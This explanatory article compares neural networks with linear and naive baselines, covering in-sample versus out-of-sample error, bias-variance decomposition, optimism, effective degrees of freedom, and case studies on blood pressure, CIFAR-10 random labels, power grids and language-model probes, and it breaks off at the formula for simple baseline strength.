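# Neural networks against linear baselines: why a good in-sample fit often fails out of sample

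## Training error, test error and the models compared

Researchers who want to predict a number, such as a patient's blood pressure or next month's return on a share, often choose between linear regression and a feed-forward neural network. Linear regression multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds up the results. A feed-forward network passes the inputs through one or more layers of weighted sums and nonlinear functions, so it can fit curves and interactions that linear regression misses. With enough training, the network will usually have the lower in-sample error, or training error, which is the average error on the data used to fit the model. People who rely on the predictions care about the out-of-sample error, or test error, which is the average error on data that played no part in fitting or choosing the model. A network with a very low training error may still predict new cases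 worse than linear regression does, or even worse than a constant guess.

A study of diet and blood pressure shows this on a small scale. In *Challenges for Predictive Modeling With Neural Network Techniques*, Spicker, Hutchinson and colleagues (2023) examined how networks perform when people report the inputs inaccurately. The journal version (Spicker, Nazemi and colleagues, 2025) has the same title and data but covers six variants of the network instead of two. The data come from 10,554 American adults in a national health survey of 2005 to 2010, none of them pregnant, on a low-sodium diet or taking drugs for high blood pressure. The models predicted diastolic blood pressure from sodium and potassium intake, which participants recalled for one or two separate days, and eight characteristics such as age and smoking. The researchers fitted every model on 8,442 people and held back the other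 2,112.

They also fitted four regressions. Two were plain, with one coefficient per input. For the other two, they transformed the intakes and started from a formula with all the identifiable three-way interactions between inputs. They then pruned it to 44 or 19 terms by cross-validation (fitting on part of the training data and scoring on the rest, in rotation). The errors below are mean squared errors, and the gap is test error minus training error.

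| Model | Training error | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, each day's intake a separate input | 126.59 | 142.88 | 16.29 |
| Network, days averaged | 128.26 | 142.12 | 13.86 |
| Selected regression, 44 terms | 132.26 | 142.05 | 9.79 |
| Selected regression, 19 terms | 132.46 | 142.05 | 9.59 |
| Plain regression, each day separate | 138.70 | 146.79 | 8.09 |
| Plain regression, days averaged | 138.71 | 146.87 | 8.16 |

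The network that ranked first of all ten models in training ranked fifth on the test set, behind both selected regressions. Its typical error was 11.95 millimetres of mercury, against 11.92 for the regressions. These figures come from a single split of the data and have no standard error, so another 2,112 people might well have reversed the order. The firmer finding is that a training lead of more than five and a half points over the best regression gave the network no advantage on new people. All six networks did beat both plain regressions on the test set, by at least three points, so the result depends heavily on which regression is used for comparison. The 2023 version gives the two selected regressions the same test error to four decimal places. Models that differ by 25 terms would seldom match so closely, so one of the figures may be a slip. The analysis is an illustration from before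 2025 and doesn't show how well the best current methods would do on these data.

### Measures of error

The squared error of a prediction is the square of the difference between the outcome and the prediction, and the mean squared error is its average over many cases. Squaring gives large misses more weight, so one miss of 10 adds as much to the total as a hundred misses of 1. Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere (2023) point out in *The out-of-sample $R^2$* that the mean squared error depends on the unit of measurement and on how much the outcome varies. A value of 142, for example, is hard to interpret without that information.

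R² removes the unit. It is 1 minus the model's mean squared error divided by the mean squared error of always predicting the average outcome. In sample, for least squares with an intercept, it lies between 0 and 1, and people read it as the share of variance that the model explains. Out of sample, Hawinkel and colleagues treat it as a contest between two prediction rules, the model and a benchmark that ignores the inputs and predicts the training mean every time:

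$$R^2_{\text{out}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y_{\text{train}})^2}$$

Both sums run over the test cases, $\hat y_i$ is the model's prediction, and $\bar y_{\text{train}}$ is the training mean. The value cannot exceed 1 but has no lower limit. A negative value means that the training mean predicts better than the model.

Suppose the training mean is 10 and four test outcomes are 8, 9, 11 and 12. Predicting the training mean for each gives squared errors of 4, 1, 1 and 4, a total of 10. A model that predicts 6, 11, 10 and 14 has squared errors of 4, 4, 1 and 4, a total of 13, so its out-of-sample R² is 1 − 13/10 = −0.3. Its predictions still correlate with the outcomes at about 0.83, because they have broadly the right order but exaggerate the spread. In sample, the R² of a least-squares regression equals the squared correlation between predictions and outcomes.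 Tipton (2026), in *Designing for Prediction*, shows that this equality does not carry over to test data, so a model's predictions can correlate well with test outcomes and still have a larger total squared error than the training mean.

A careful comparison needs three sets of data. *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models*, a set of course notes from the University of Edinburgh, uses the training set to fit the coefficients or weights, the validation set to choose between variants, such as 16 or 32 hidden units, and the test set for one final measurement. The third set is needed because the best of many variants on the validation set has usually had some luck there, which makes its score too good. Even an untouched test set estimates future error fairly only if future cases resemble it, which is often not the case.

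The generalisation gap is out-of-sample error minus in-sample error. It is normally positive, and statisticians use "optimism" for the expected amount by which training error understates error on new outcomes. A wide gap is a common sign of overfitting, which means fitting chance features of the training data in a way that worsens predictions on new data. The size of the gap is a poor basis for choosing a model, though. In the dietary study, the plain regressions have the smallest gaps and the worst test errors, and the model with the smallest gap is the second-worst predictor of the ten. Spicker and colleagues similarly note that a network can overfit and still predict as well as its rivals, although its training error is then no longer a reliable guide to how well it predicts new data.

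### The two formulas

With $p$ inputs $x_1, \dots, x_p$, linear regression predicts

$$f(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{p} \beta_j x_j$$

It has one coefficient per input plus the intercept $\beta_0$. Twenty inputs therefore need 21 parameters.

A feed-forward network with one hidden layer of $K$ units predicts

$$f(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \beta_k\, g\Big(w_{k0} + \sum_{j=1}^{p} w_{kj} x_j\Big)$$

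Each hidden unit forms its own weighted sum of the inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function $g$ to it. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The output is a linear regression on the $K$ results. Unlike in ordinary regression, training has to find the transformed inputs as well as their coefficients.

A network with 20 inputs and 32 hidden units has 705 parameters, more than 33 times as many as the regression. Each hidden unit has 20 weights and an intercept, which makes 32 × 21 = 672 parameters, and the output layer adds 32 coefficients and an intercept. The general formula is (inputs + 1) × hidden units + (hidden units + 1) × outputs. A FutureLearn course on machine learning in finance gives a smaller example with 3 inputs, 4 hidden units and 2 outputs, which has 26 parameters.

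### Why training error cannot choose between them

Linear regression includes the constant guess as a special case. If the best constant for the training data is 10, a regression with an intercept of 10 and every other coefficient set to zero makes the same predictions. The regression's lowest possible training error is therefore never higher than the constant's. It is usually a little lower, even when the inputs are random noise, because the inputs correlate slightly with the outcomes by chance.

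The same argument applies to the network. With ReLU units, any number $z$ equals $g(z) - g(-z)$, so two hidden units with opposite weights can reproduce a linear regression exactly while the other 30 have output coefficients of zero. Some setting of the 705 parameters therefore matches the best regression's training error, and other settings may lower it further. Statisticians call two models nested when one contains the other. The richer model's lowest achievable training error is always at least as low as the simpler model's, whatever the data, so this advantage is no evidence of which will predict better.

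The University of Edinburgh notes compare polynomial curves of increasing degree. Training error fell with each higher degree, as it must. Validation error was lowest at the fifth degree and nearly as low at the fourth, sixth and seventh, while the ninth-degree curve showed clear signs of overfitting.

The argument concerns the best fit each formula allows. Least squares finds that fit directly for a regression. Network training adjusts the weights step by step and may stall before reaching the best fit, or researchers may stop it early to limit overfitting. A real network can therefore have a higher training error than a regression, even though its formula is flexible enough to fit as well. The usual cause is the training procedure or a deliberate limit on overfitting.

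### Noise, bias and variance

What decides test error is easiest to see by imagining the whole exercise many times over. Each time, researchers draw a fresh training set of the same size, fit the model, and predict the outcome for a new case with the same inputs $x$. Let $f(x)$ be the true average outcome at those inputs and $\hat f(x)$ the fitted model's prediction. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, gives the standard split of the expected squared error:

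$$E\big[(Y - \hat f(x))^2\big] = \operatorname{Var}(Y) + \big(E[\hat f(x)] - f(x)\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}\big(\hat f(x)\big)$$

The first term is irreducible noise, the variance of outcomes among cases with identical inputs, which would remain even if $f$ were known exactly. The second is the squared bias, which is the squared difference between $f$ and the average prediction over all those training sets. The third is the variance of the predictions across training sets. The cross terms vanish because the new case's noise is independent of the training set. Averaging over test inputs gives the same decomposition for the overall test error, as in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2020).

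A linear regression fitted to a curved relationship has bias that more data will not remove, but it has few parameters to estimate, so its predictions may vary little between training sets. A network can fit the curve, but it can also fit chance patterns in one sample. In an invented example, the noise variance is 100, the regression has squared bias 4 and variance 1, and the network has squared bias 1 and variance 8. The regression's expected test error is 105 and the network's is 109, although the network's average prediction is closer to the truth. If both models are given ten times as much data from the same relationship, and each variance falls to a tenth, the regression's expected test error becomes 104.1 and the network's 101.8.

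Shmueli works through a case where the true model, a regression on two inputs, predicts worse than a regression that leaves one of them out. The condition, which Shmueli takes from Wu, Harris and McAuley, can be simplified when only one input is omitted. The smaller model then predicts better if the noise variance exceeds the squared coefficient of the omitted input times the variation in that input that the other does not explain. Noisy data, a small true coefficient, strongly correlated inputs and a small sample all favour the smaller model. With 100 observations, a noise variance of 1 and two standardised, uncorrelated inputs, leaving one out improves prediction if its true coefficient is below 0.1. If the two inputs correlate at 0.9, the threshold rises to about 0.23.

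Variance can also make a linear regression predict poorly, even when the model has exactly the right form. Tipton derives how much of the outcome's variance the inputs must truly explain for least squares to be expected to predict held-out cases as well as the mean does. With 20 inputs and 100 observations, they must explain about 22 per cent, on the favourable assumption that no observation has unusual influence on the fit. With 1,000 observations, the figure drops to about 2.2 per cent. Tipton applied the method to a published study that predicted personality from smartphone behaviour and concluded that ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, had a reasonable prospect of beating the mean there, but least squares did not.

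The true function in the dietary study is unknown, so we can't tell how much of each model's error was bias and how much was variance. The accompanying simulations are more informative because Spicker and colleagues chose the true function themselves. In one, the outcome depended on the ratio of two intakes, so the linear regression had the wrong form, and both models were given only noisy reports of the intakes. With 12,000 people, the networks tended to do better than the regression in training and worse on test data, though mostly by small margins. In another simulation, with 40,000 people and a strongly nonlinear outcome, the network beat the regression substantially when the inputs were exact, but the two performed about equally once the researchers added reporting errors. Such errors raise the lowest test error any model can achieve, and they smooth out the nonlinearity that gave the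 network its advantage.

A network with 705 parameters does not necessarily have more variance than a linear model with 21. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat brought the bias-variance decomposition to neural networks in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (1992), and held that "the price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance". In *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018), Neal, Mittal and colleagues found that the 1992 paper's own network experiments did not support this claim. They then trained networks with one hidden layer on 50 resampled training sets at each width, and found that bias and total variance both fell as the layer widened, even with only 100 training images. The variance due to the choice of training data rose slowly and levelled off, while the variance due to random starting weights, which least squares does not have, shrank.

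The decomposition is an identity, but the trade-off between its terms has exceptions. One is double descent, in which test error rises as a model nears the size at which it can fit the training data exactly, then falls as the model grows further. The measurements by Neal and colleagues also have limits. On the 100-image task, they had to tune the training step size for each width to get steadily falling bias, and adding layers did not produce the same variance trend as widening the network. They also compared networks only with other networks, so their results don't show whether the widest ones would have beaten a linear regression on a small, noisy table of data.

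## What a low in-sample error can hide

Training error is usually lower than error on new data because the model is tested on the same outcomes it was fitted to. Suppose a clinic's reading of one patient's blood pressure is 5 points too high by chance. A flexible model raises its prediction for that patient to fit the reading, which lowers its training error. A second reading would probably not have the same error, so the higher prediction would be less accurate. The statistician Bradley Efron used the term optimism for the gap between training error and error on new data in 1986, according to *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* (2021). The size of this gap has an exact formula.

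### The formula for optimism

Take $n$ training cases and hold their inputs fixed. Each outcome $y_i$ is a true average $\mu_i$ plus independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and $\hat y_i$ is the model's prediction for that case after training. Now imagine a second outcome $y_i^*$ for each case, with the same inputs and fresh noise. Measuring outcomes and predictions from $\mu_i$ and expanding the squares gives

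$$E(y_i - \hat y_i)^2 = \sigma^2 + E(\hat y_i - \mu_i)^2 - 2\operatorname{Cov}(y_i, \hat y_i)$$

$$E(y_i^* - \hat y_i)^2 = \sigma^2 + E(\hat y_i - \mu_i)^2$$

Both lines contain the noise variance and the model's own error around $\mu_i$. Only the training error has a covariance term, because training pulls each prediction towards its own outcome. The fresh outcome played no part in training, so its covariance with the prediction is zero. Subtracting the training line from the other and averaging over the cases gives Efron's result:

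$$\text{optimism} = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \operatorname{Cov}(y_i, \hat y_i)$$

The result holds for any fitting procedure, as Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) point out in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*. A constant prediction fixed before data collection has no optimism. A model that reproduces every training outcome has zero training error, but the covariance between its prediction and the outcome is $\sigma^2$ for each case, so its expected error on new outcomes at the same inputs is $2\sigma^2$.

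In linear regression, each prediction is a weighted sum of all the training outcomes. The covariance of an outcome with its own prediction is $\sigma^2$ times that outcome's weight in the sum. These weights add up to $p$ over all the cases, where $p$ is the number of coefficients including any intercept, so the optimism is $2p\sigma^2/n$. With 100 cases, 10 coefficients and a noise variance of 1, the optimism is 0.20. If the true relationship is linear, the expected training error is 0.90 and the expected error on new outcomes is 1.10. The true function would have an expected error of 1.00, so the training error is lower than any model could be expected to achieve on new data.

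New cases seldom have the same inputs as old ones. *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (2017) treats this as the assumption that most realistic prediction problems need to drop. For $d$ normally distributed inputs and no intercept, Patil and colleagues give the expected gap between test and training error as

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{d}{n} + \frac{d}{n-d-1}\right)$$

With 10 inputs and 100 cases, the expected test error is 1.11 instead of 1.10, which hardly matters, but the difference is large when there are many inputs.

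### Fifty irrelevant inputs

Suppose a researcher fits a linear regression with an intercept to 100 rows of data, where the outcome is pure noise with variance 1 and the 50 normally distributed inputs are unrelated to it. After the intercept, 99 independent directions of variation remain in the outcomes, and the inputs capture 50 of them. The expected in-sample R² is therefore 50/99, or about 0.51, which many readers would take to mean the model explains half the variance.

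| Expected squared error | Training mean | Regression on 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| New outcomes, same inputs | 1.01 | 1.51 |
| New outcomes, new inputs | 1.01 | 2.06 |

Compared with predicting the mean, the regression halves the training error but doubles the test error, so its out-of-sample R² is about −1. More than a third of the gap between the two errors comes from the new inputs, because the 51 coefficients are fitted to the particular combinations of inputs in the training rows and new combinations magnify their errors. Adjusted R², which corrects for the number of coefficients, would average zero here. That would suggest the inputs may be useless, but it would not show that the regression has twice the test error of the mean.

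### Effective degrees of freedom

A network has no simple formula for the covariances. Statisticians therefore divide their sum by the noise variance and call the result the effective degrees of freedom:

$$\text{df} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname{Cov}(y_i, \hat y_i), \qquad \text{optimism} = \frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\,\text{df}$$

A model's effective degrees of freedom measure how strongly its predictions respond to the outcomes it was trained on, added up over all training cases. For least squares, this total equals the number of coefficients. For other models, researchers can estimate it by changing each outcome slightly in turn, retraining, and recording how far the prediction for that case moves. If raising an outcome by 1 raises its own prediction by 0.3, the case contributes 0.3 to the total.

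Zhou and Landsittel (2026) did this for small feed-forward networks in *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom*. Their simulated data had 200 cases and a yes-or-no outcome that was "yes" 30 per cent of the time, regardless of the inputs. They varied the weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The table gives some of their estimates.

| Inputs | Hidden units | Parameters | Effective df, decay 0.01 | Effective df, decay 0.1 |
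|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 binary | 10 | 41 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| 2 continuous | 10 | 41 | 39.1 | 6.6 |
| 8 continuous | 2 | 21 | 36.1 | 26.8 |
| 8 binary | 10 | 101 | 124.2 | 59.3 |
| 8 continuous | 10 | 101 | 178.4 | 116.4 |

The parameter count can greatly overstate a network's effective degrees of freedom. Two binary inputs allow only four distinct combinations, so a network with 41 parameters can adjust only four predictions. Weight decay lowers the effective degrees of freedom further by limiting how far the weights follow the outcomes. The parameter count can also be too low, because training also fits the transformed inputs. The network in the last row, with 101 parameters and weak decay, had 178 effective degrees of freedom out of a possible 200. Its outcomes have a variance of 0.21, so its squared training error would understate its error on new outcomes by about 0.37.

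Ten years earlier, Gao and Jojic (2016) had reported far lower figures in *Degrees of Freedom in Deep Neural Networks*. On synthetic data with 5,000 training cases, their networks had roughly one effective degree of freedom per hundred parameters. They also ranked networks by training error plus a penalty for complexity. This ranking agreed almost perfectly with cross-validation when the penalty used effective degrees of freedom, but ran in the opposite direction when it used the parameter count. The ratio of one to a hundred is no guide to other networks, because it depends on the data, the penalty and the training method, and these networks had sigmoid units and a pre-training stage that was common at the time.

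The measure also can't distinguish between models that fit the training outcomes exactly. All such models have $n$ effective degrees of freedom, as Patil and colleagues note, although some predict new cases well.

### Networks trained on random labels

The best-known demonstration of how much noise a network can fit is *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016; conference version 2017). They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour training images in ten classes. They replaced every training label with a random one and trained several networks with the same settings as for the true labels. The figures below are for runs without weight decay or other explicit regularisation. The AlexNet and Inception networks are reduced versions of designs made for images.

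| Network | True labels: training accuracy | True labels: test accuracy | Random labels: training accuracy | Random labels: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward, 1 hidden layer | 100.0% | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |
| Feed-forward, 3 hidden layers | 100.0% | 52.4% | 100.0% | 10.5% |
| Small AlexNet | 100.0% | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Small Inception | 100.0% | 85.8% | 100.0% | 9.8% |

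Guessing gives 10 per cent accuracy. All eight runs have almost the same training accuracy, but their test accuracy ranges from useless to good. The result also held on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. A larger Inception network learned 95.2 per cent of the random labels there and classified 0.11 per cent of the test images correctly. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on true ones, so quick and smooth training is not evidence of a real relationship either.

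Zhang and colleagues also proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and $2n + d$ weights can fit any outcomes for $n$ distinct cases with $d$ inputs. The construction uses $d$ weights to project the cases onto a line, then sorts them and gives each case a hidden unit that switches on just before it. If the output coefficients are set in that order, each one can fit its own case without changing the fit to earlier cases. For 100 cases and 20 inputs, 220 weights are enough. The theorem shows that such weights exist, but not whether ordinary training would find them, which the experiments test.

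When the researchers randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, but test error rose gradually with the share of random labels. The networks were therefore using the remaining signal while also fitting the noise, so these experiments do not show that networks trained on true labels merely memorise. Even a network trained on random labels may learn something about its inputs. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) describes evidence that the inner layers of such networks keep some ability to generalise, even when the final outputs do not.

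The study was designed to examine why networks generalise, not to compare them with linear models, but it does contain one useful comparison. A Gaussian kernel method, which amounts to linear regression on a fixed transformation of the pixels, had a test error of 46 per cent (54 per cent accuracy) without regularisation, slightly better than either feed-forward network in the table. *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2021), the republished version of the paper, adds a survey of later work and concludes that a full mathematical explanation of generalisation was still missing.

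### Five things behind a low training error

Fitting noise is one of several ways to get a low training error from a model that will disappoint in use.

| Hidden problem | Why training error is low | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised noise | Predictions follow chance features of the training outcomes | Training error stays almost as low after the researcher shuffles the outcomes |
| Duplicated rows | The model can recall a case it was trained on | Test error rises once all copies of a case are on the same side of the split |
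| Leaked inputs | An input carries information that will be missing when the model is in use | Error is implausibly low and jumps when the researcher drops one input |
| Shortcuts | An input tracks the outcome only where the data came from | Error is low on random held-out rows and high at another site or in another year |
| Near-constant outputs | The outcomes vary little, or one class dominates | Predictions barely differ between cases, and a constant guess has about the same error |

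A random test set reliably exposes only memorised noise. The other problems can leave the test error low too. Suppose one hospital treats most of the severe cases and prints its name on its X-rays. A network can predict severity from the name equally well on held-out X-rays from the same collection, but it will fail at a hospital that prints nothing. Near-constant outputs are easier to overlook because nothing is wrong with the data. If 97 of every 100 card payments are honest, a network that labels every payment honest has a 3 per cent error in both training and testing but never catches a fraud.

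*AI Mental Models* (Anthony, 2026), a study of human reasoning, shows how much results can change between in-sample fit and held-out data. Anthony trained networks on the 64 classic syllogisms, which are pairs of premises such as "all A are B" and "some B are C", to predict what share of people choose each of nine responses, including "no valid conclusion". Preliminary runs had suggested that near-perfect in-sample fits were possible, though Anthony gives no figures for them. Under five-fold cross-validation, a feed-forward network with 64 hidden units reached a correlation of 0.71 between predicted and actual shares (95 per cent interval 0.63 to 0.78, from resampling the syllogisms).

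The network had 2,505 parameters and only about 51 syllogisms to learn from in each fold, so a close training fit was to be expected. A network with 4 hidden units and 165 parameters did about as well on held-out syllogisms, with a correlation of 0.73. The larger network's correlation ranged from 0.59 to 0.85 across folds, so a single split could have made it look weaker or stronger. Even its correlation of 0.71 probably overstates what it had learned about individual syllogisms. Some responses are common and others rare across the whole set, so predicting the average response profile for every syllogism would also give a positive correlation. For "no valid conclusion" alone, the correlation was 0.46.

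### Three checks

The easiest check is to shuffle the outcomes among the training rows, leave the inputs alone, and retrain the model with identical settings. If the training error is nearly as low as before, the original training error was no evidence of a relationship between inputs and outcomes. If it is much higher, the inputs carry information about the outcomes in these data, though it may still come from a leak or a shortcut. Repeating the shuffle shows how much the result varies. With 19 shuffles and no real relationship, the original training error would be lower than all the shuffled ones only one time in 20.

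For least squares with an intercept, the average in-sample R² over all possible shuffles is exactly the number of inputs divided by $n - 1$, which gives the 50/99 in the noise example. Networks have no such formula, so their average has to be estimated from the shuffled fits. To put a model's tendency to fit noise on a familiar scale, Patil and colleagues propose training it on pure noise, measuring the gap between its test and training error, and finding how many inputs least squares would need to have the same gap. With 100 cases and a noise variance of 1, a network with a gap of 0.5 is about as prone to fitting noise as a least-squares regression on 22 inputs.

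The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that test accuracy after shuffling should be about $1/k$ with $k$ equally common classes. To check the whole procedure, the researcher has to shuffle every outcome, including those in the test set, before any other step and then rerun the full analysis. If the test score is better than guessing over repeated shuffles, that points to a fault, such as choosing the inputs by their correlation with the outcome across all rows, including the test set. This check will miss duplicated rows and leaked columns, because shuffling breaks their link with the outcome.

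Next, the researcher can plot error against training size by training on random subsets of increasing size and scoring each fit on the same validation data. For a correct linear model with 10 normally distributed inputs, no intercept and a noise variance of 1, the expected training error is 0.50 with 20 cases, 0.80 with 50 and 0.99 with 1,000, while the expected validation error is 2.11, 1.26 and 1.01. Training error rises toward the noise variance as validation error falls toward it. A validation curve that is still falling suggests that more data would help. If both curves have flattened at a similar level that is too high, more rows of the same kind will help little, and the model needs better inputs or a different form. When a network fits every subset exactly, its training error is always zero and only the validation curve is informative. Plotting a linear baseline on the same axes shows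 whether the network is catching up as the data grow.

The last check is to compare the spread of the predictions with the spread of the outcomes on held-out data. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the predictions divided by that of the outcomes, and let $r$ be their correlation. If predictions and outcomes have the same average, and the training mean is close to it, then

$$R^2_{\text{out}} \approx 2rs - s^2$$

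For a given correlation $r$, the out-of-sample R² is highest when $s = r$, so good predictions vary less than the outcomes do. If $s$ is near zero, the model is close to a constant guess, however small its error looks. If $s$ is more than twice $r$, the model predicts worse than the mean does. In the noise example, the predictions for new cases vary about as much as the outcomes but have no correlation with them, so $s$ is about 1, $r$ is 0 and the out-of-sample R² is about −1. When $s$ is larger than $r$, shrinking the predictions towards the mean would reduce the squared error, and the researcher can use the validation set to estimate how far to shrink them.

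### A large gap can belong to the better model

A wide gap is still not a reason to reject a model. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) stress in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that the gap does not show how low either error is. On CIFAR-10 with true labels, the feed-forward network with three hidden layers has a gap of almost 48 percentage points. A rule that assigns every image to the same class has no gap, because it is right 10 per cent of the time on both the training and test sets, but the network is about five times as accurate on new images.

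Even if a network's error rises more than a competing model's on new data, the network still predicts better when its advantage in training is larger than that extra rise. In the dietary study, the network that ranked first in training had a large enough advantage over the plain regressions, but not over the selected ones.

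## Choosing naive and linear baselines

A network's test error is hard to interpret without another model's error for comparison. In the dietary study, the conclusion about the network depended on which regression it was compared with. To avoid picking a baseline that gives the result they want, researchers can build four baselines, from least to most flexible, before they train any network.

| Baseline | Prediction | What it means if the network does no better |
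|---|---|---|
| Constant | Training mean, median or most common class | The network gets nothing useful from the inputs, or its training failed |
| Domain rule | Last value, same season last year, no change, or the sum of the parts | The network adds nothing to what people in the field can predict without training a model |
| Penalised linear regression on the same inputs | Weighted sum of the inputs, with a penalty on large coefficients | Fitting curves and interactions did not repay the extra variance |
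| Tuned tree ensemble | Combined output of many decision trees | The relationship may be nonlinear, but capturing it does not take a network |

The best constant prediction depends on the measure of error. The mean minimises squared error, the median minimises absolute error, and the most common class gives the highest accuracy. Domain rules require some knowledge of the subject but no training. For share prices, the last observed value is hard to beat as a forecast, and last December's sales are a sensible forecast for this December's. In biology, the "no change" rule predicts that altering a gene leaves the cell as it was, and the "sum of the parts" rule predicts the joint effect of two alterations by adding their separate effects.

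The regression needs a penalty because plain least squares can be a very weak baseline. In the example with 50 irrelevant inputs, it had twice the test error of predicting the mean. A penalty shrinks the coefficients towards zero and the predictions towards the mean, so a regression with a penalty tuned on validation data will seldom do much worse than the mean. If a network beats only the unpenalised regression, the improvement may come from weight decay or early stopping rather than from nonlinearity.

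A decision tree sorts cases into groups with yes-or-no questions about the inputs and predicts one value for each group. Gradient boosting, a common way to combine trees, adds them one at a time and fits each new tree to the remaining errors. These ensembles are often hard to beat on tabular data, so a comparison without them may leave out the model likely to perform best.

### The baselines on an electricity grid

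In *Revisiting Deep AC-OPF*, Dada and Lawrence (2025) applied most of these baselines to a problem in electricity supply. Grid operators repeatedly calculate the cheapest generator settings that meet demand within the limits of the equipment. Exact solvers are slow, so researchers train neural networks to predict the voltage at every node of the grid from the demand at each node. Dada and Lawrence tested DeepOPF-V, a feed-forward network that they describe as state of the art, and their own OPFormer-V. OPFormer-V uses a transformer, a design that learns how much weight to give each node's data when processing another node. The table shows the percentage of the variance in voltage angle that each method left unexplained on test data.

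| Method | 30-node grid | 118-node grid | 30-node grid, OPF-Learn data |
|---|---|---|---|
| One average for the whole grid | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Separate average for each node | 2.5 | 6.6 | 13.9 |
| DC approximation | 50.2 | 67.9 | not tested |
| Linear regression on demand | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| DeepOPF-V | 0.23 | 1.09 | 13.9 |
| OPFormer-V, demand only | 0.006 | 0.03 | 11.1 |

On the first grid, DeepOPF-V explains 99.8 per cent of the variance, but linear regression does slightly better, and a separate average for each node, which ignores demand, already explains 97.5 per cent. A network compared only with the DC approximation, a simplified physical model that engineers have long used, would seem to be a large improvement. For voltage magnitude, the DC approximation did worse than the whole-grid average, so a domain rule is not always a stronger baseline than a constant.

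Linear regression beat DeepOPF-V on all three datasets and OPFormer-V on one. Dada and Lawrence conclude that current networks offer only "marginal improvements" over linear methods, but this understates OPFormer-V's improvement. Its squared error was about a third lower than the regression's on the larger grid and 26 times lower on the smaller one. The regression does well partly because Dada and Lawrence made the first two datasets by varying demand by up to 50 per cent around a typical level. This changed the voltage at each node fairly little, and a smooth curve is close to a straight line over a short range.

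### Equal inputs and equal tuning

A fair baseline gets the same information as the network. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) measured how much difference this can make. Language models split text into pieces called tokens and compute a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Researchers train small classifiers called probes to detect a property of the text from these activations, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses the activations as a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature matches a recognisable concept and that this makes the property easier to detect.

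Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no datasets and compared logistic regression on autoencoder features with five methods on the raw activations, including logistic regression and a feed-forward network. When both sides used only the last token, the autoencoder probes won 2.2 per cent of the time. When the autoencoder probes could use every token in the text and the baselines still had only the last one, the win rate rose to 19.6 per cent on 60 of the datasets. It fell to 8.7 per cent once the baselines could use every token too, so more than half of the apparent wins had come from the extra input.

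The study also tested whether the new probes would help someone who already had the baselines. For each dataset, it selected the method with the best validation score and recorded that method's test score. Under ordinary conditions, with plenty of balanced data, the selected method was an autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, but including these probes among the options slightly lowered the average test score. All the autoencoder probes were logistic regressions, whereas the baselines also included nonlinear methods. The study therefore shows that the autoencoder's features seldom gave a linear model an advantage over standard methods on the raw activations, but it does not compare networks and linear models in general.

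Equal tuning is harder to define. Kantamneni and colleagues tried ten settings of each method. For logistic regression, ten penalty values cover most of the useful range. Ten random combinations cover much less for a feed-forward network, which has a depth, width, learning rate and weight decay to choose. Equal computing time also favors the regression, which could try thousands of settings while the network tries a few. A more useful rule is to tune each model until its best validation score stops improving, and to report how many settings that took. In practice, the network often has the advantage because its developers tune it for weeks and run the baseline once with default settings.

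### Errors relative to a naive forecast

Forecasters often want to compare accuracy across series with different units. Percentage errors do this, but they become infinite when an outcome is zero. Hyndman and Koehler (2006) gave real examples in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, including monthly returns on Disney shares and sales of a lubricant. They proposed the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) instead, which mlr-org, a group that publishes forecasting software, gives in this form:

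$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|y_i - \hat y_i|}{\frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}|z_t - z_{t-m}|}$$

The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides the model's mean absolute error over $n$ test cases by the mean absolute error of a naive rule within the training series $z$, which has $T$ observations. The naive rule predicts the value from $m$ observations earlier, which is the last value when $m = 1$ and, for monthly data, the value from the same month a year earlier when $m = 12$. A MASE of 2 means the model's test errors are on average twice as large as the naive rule's errors in training.

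The mlr-org documentation describes any MASE below 1 as better than the naive baseline. This can be wrong because MASE divides the model's error in the test period by the naive rule's error in the training period. Suppose a series changed by an average of 1.5 a month in the training period but by only 0.5 in a calmer test period. A model with a mean absolute error of 0.9 has a MASE of 0.6, but repeating the last value does better, with a MASE of 0.33. Conversely, a forecast for a year ahead may have a MASE of 2 and still beat repeating the last value, because the denominator measures changes over only one step. Reporting the naive rule's own MASE on the same test cases avoids both mistakes.

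### Simple baseline strength

Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, measure how much of a network's lead over a trivial predictor a simpler model can recover. They call this simple baseline strength:

$$\text{strength} = \frac{M_{\text{baseline}} - M_{\text{trivial}}}{M_{\text{network}} - M_{\text{trivial}}}$$

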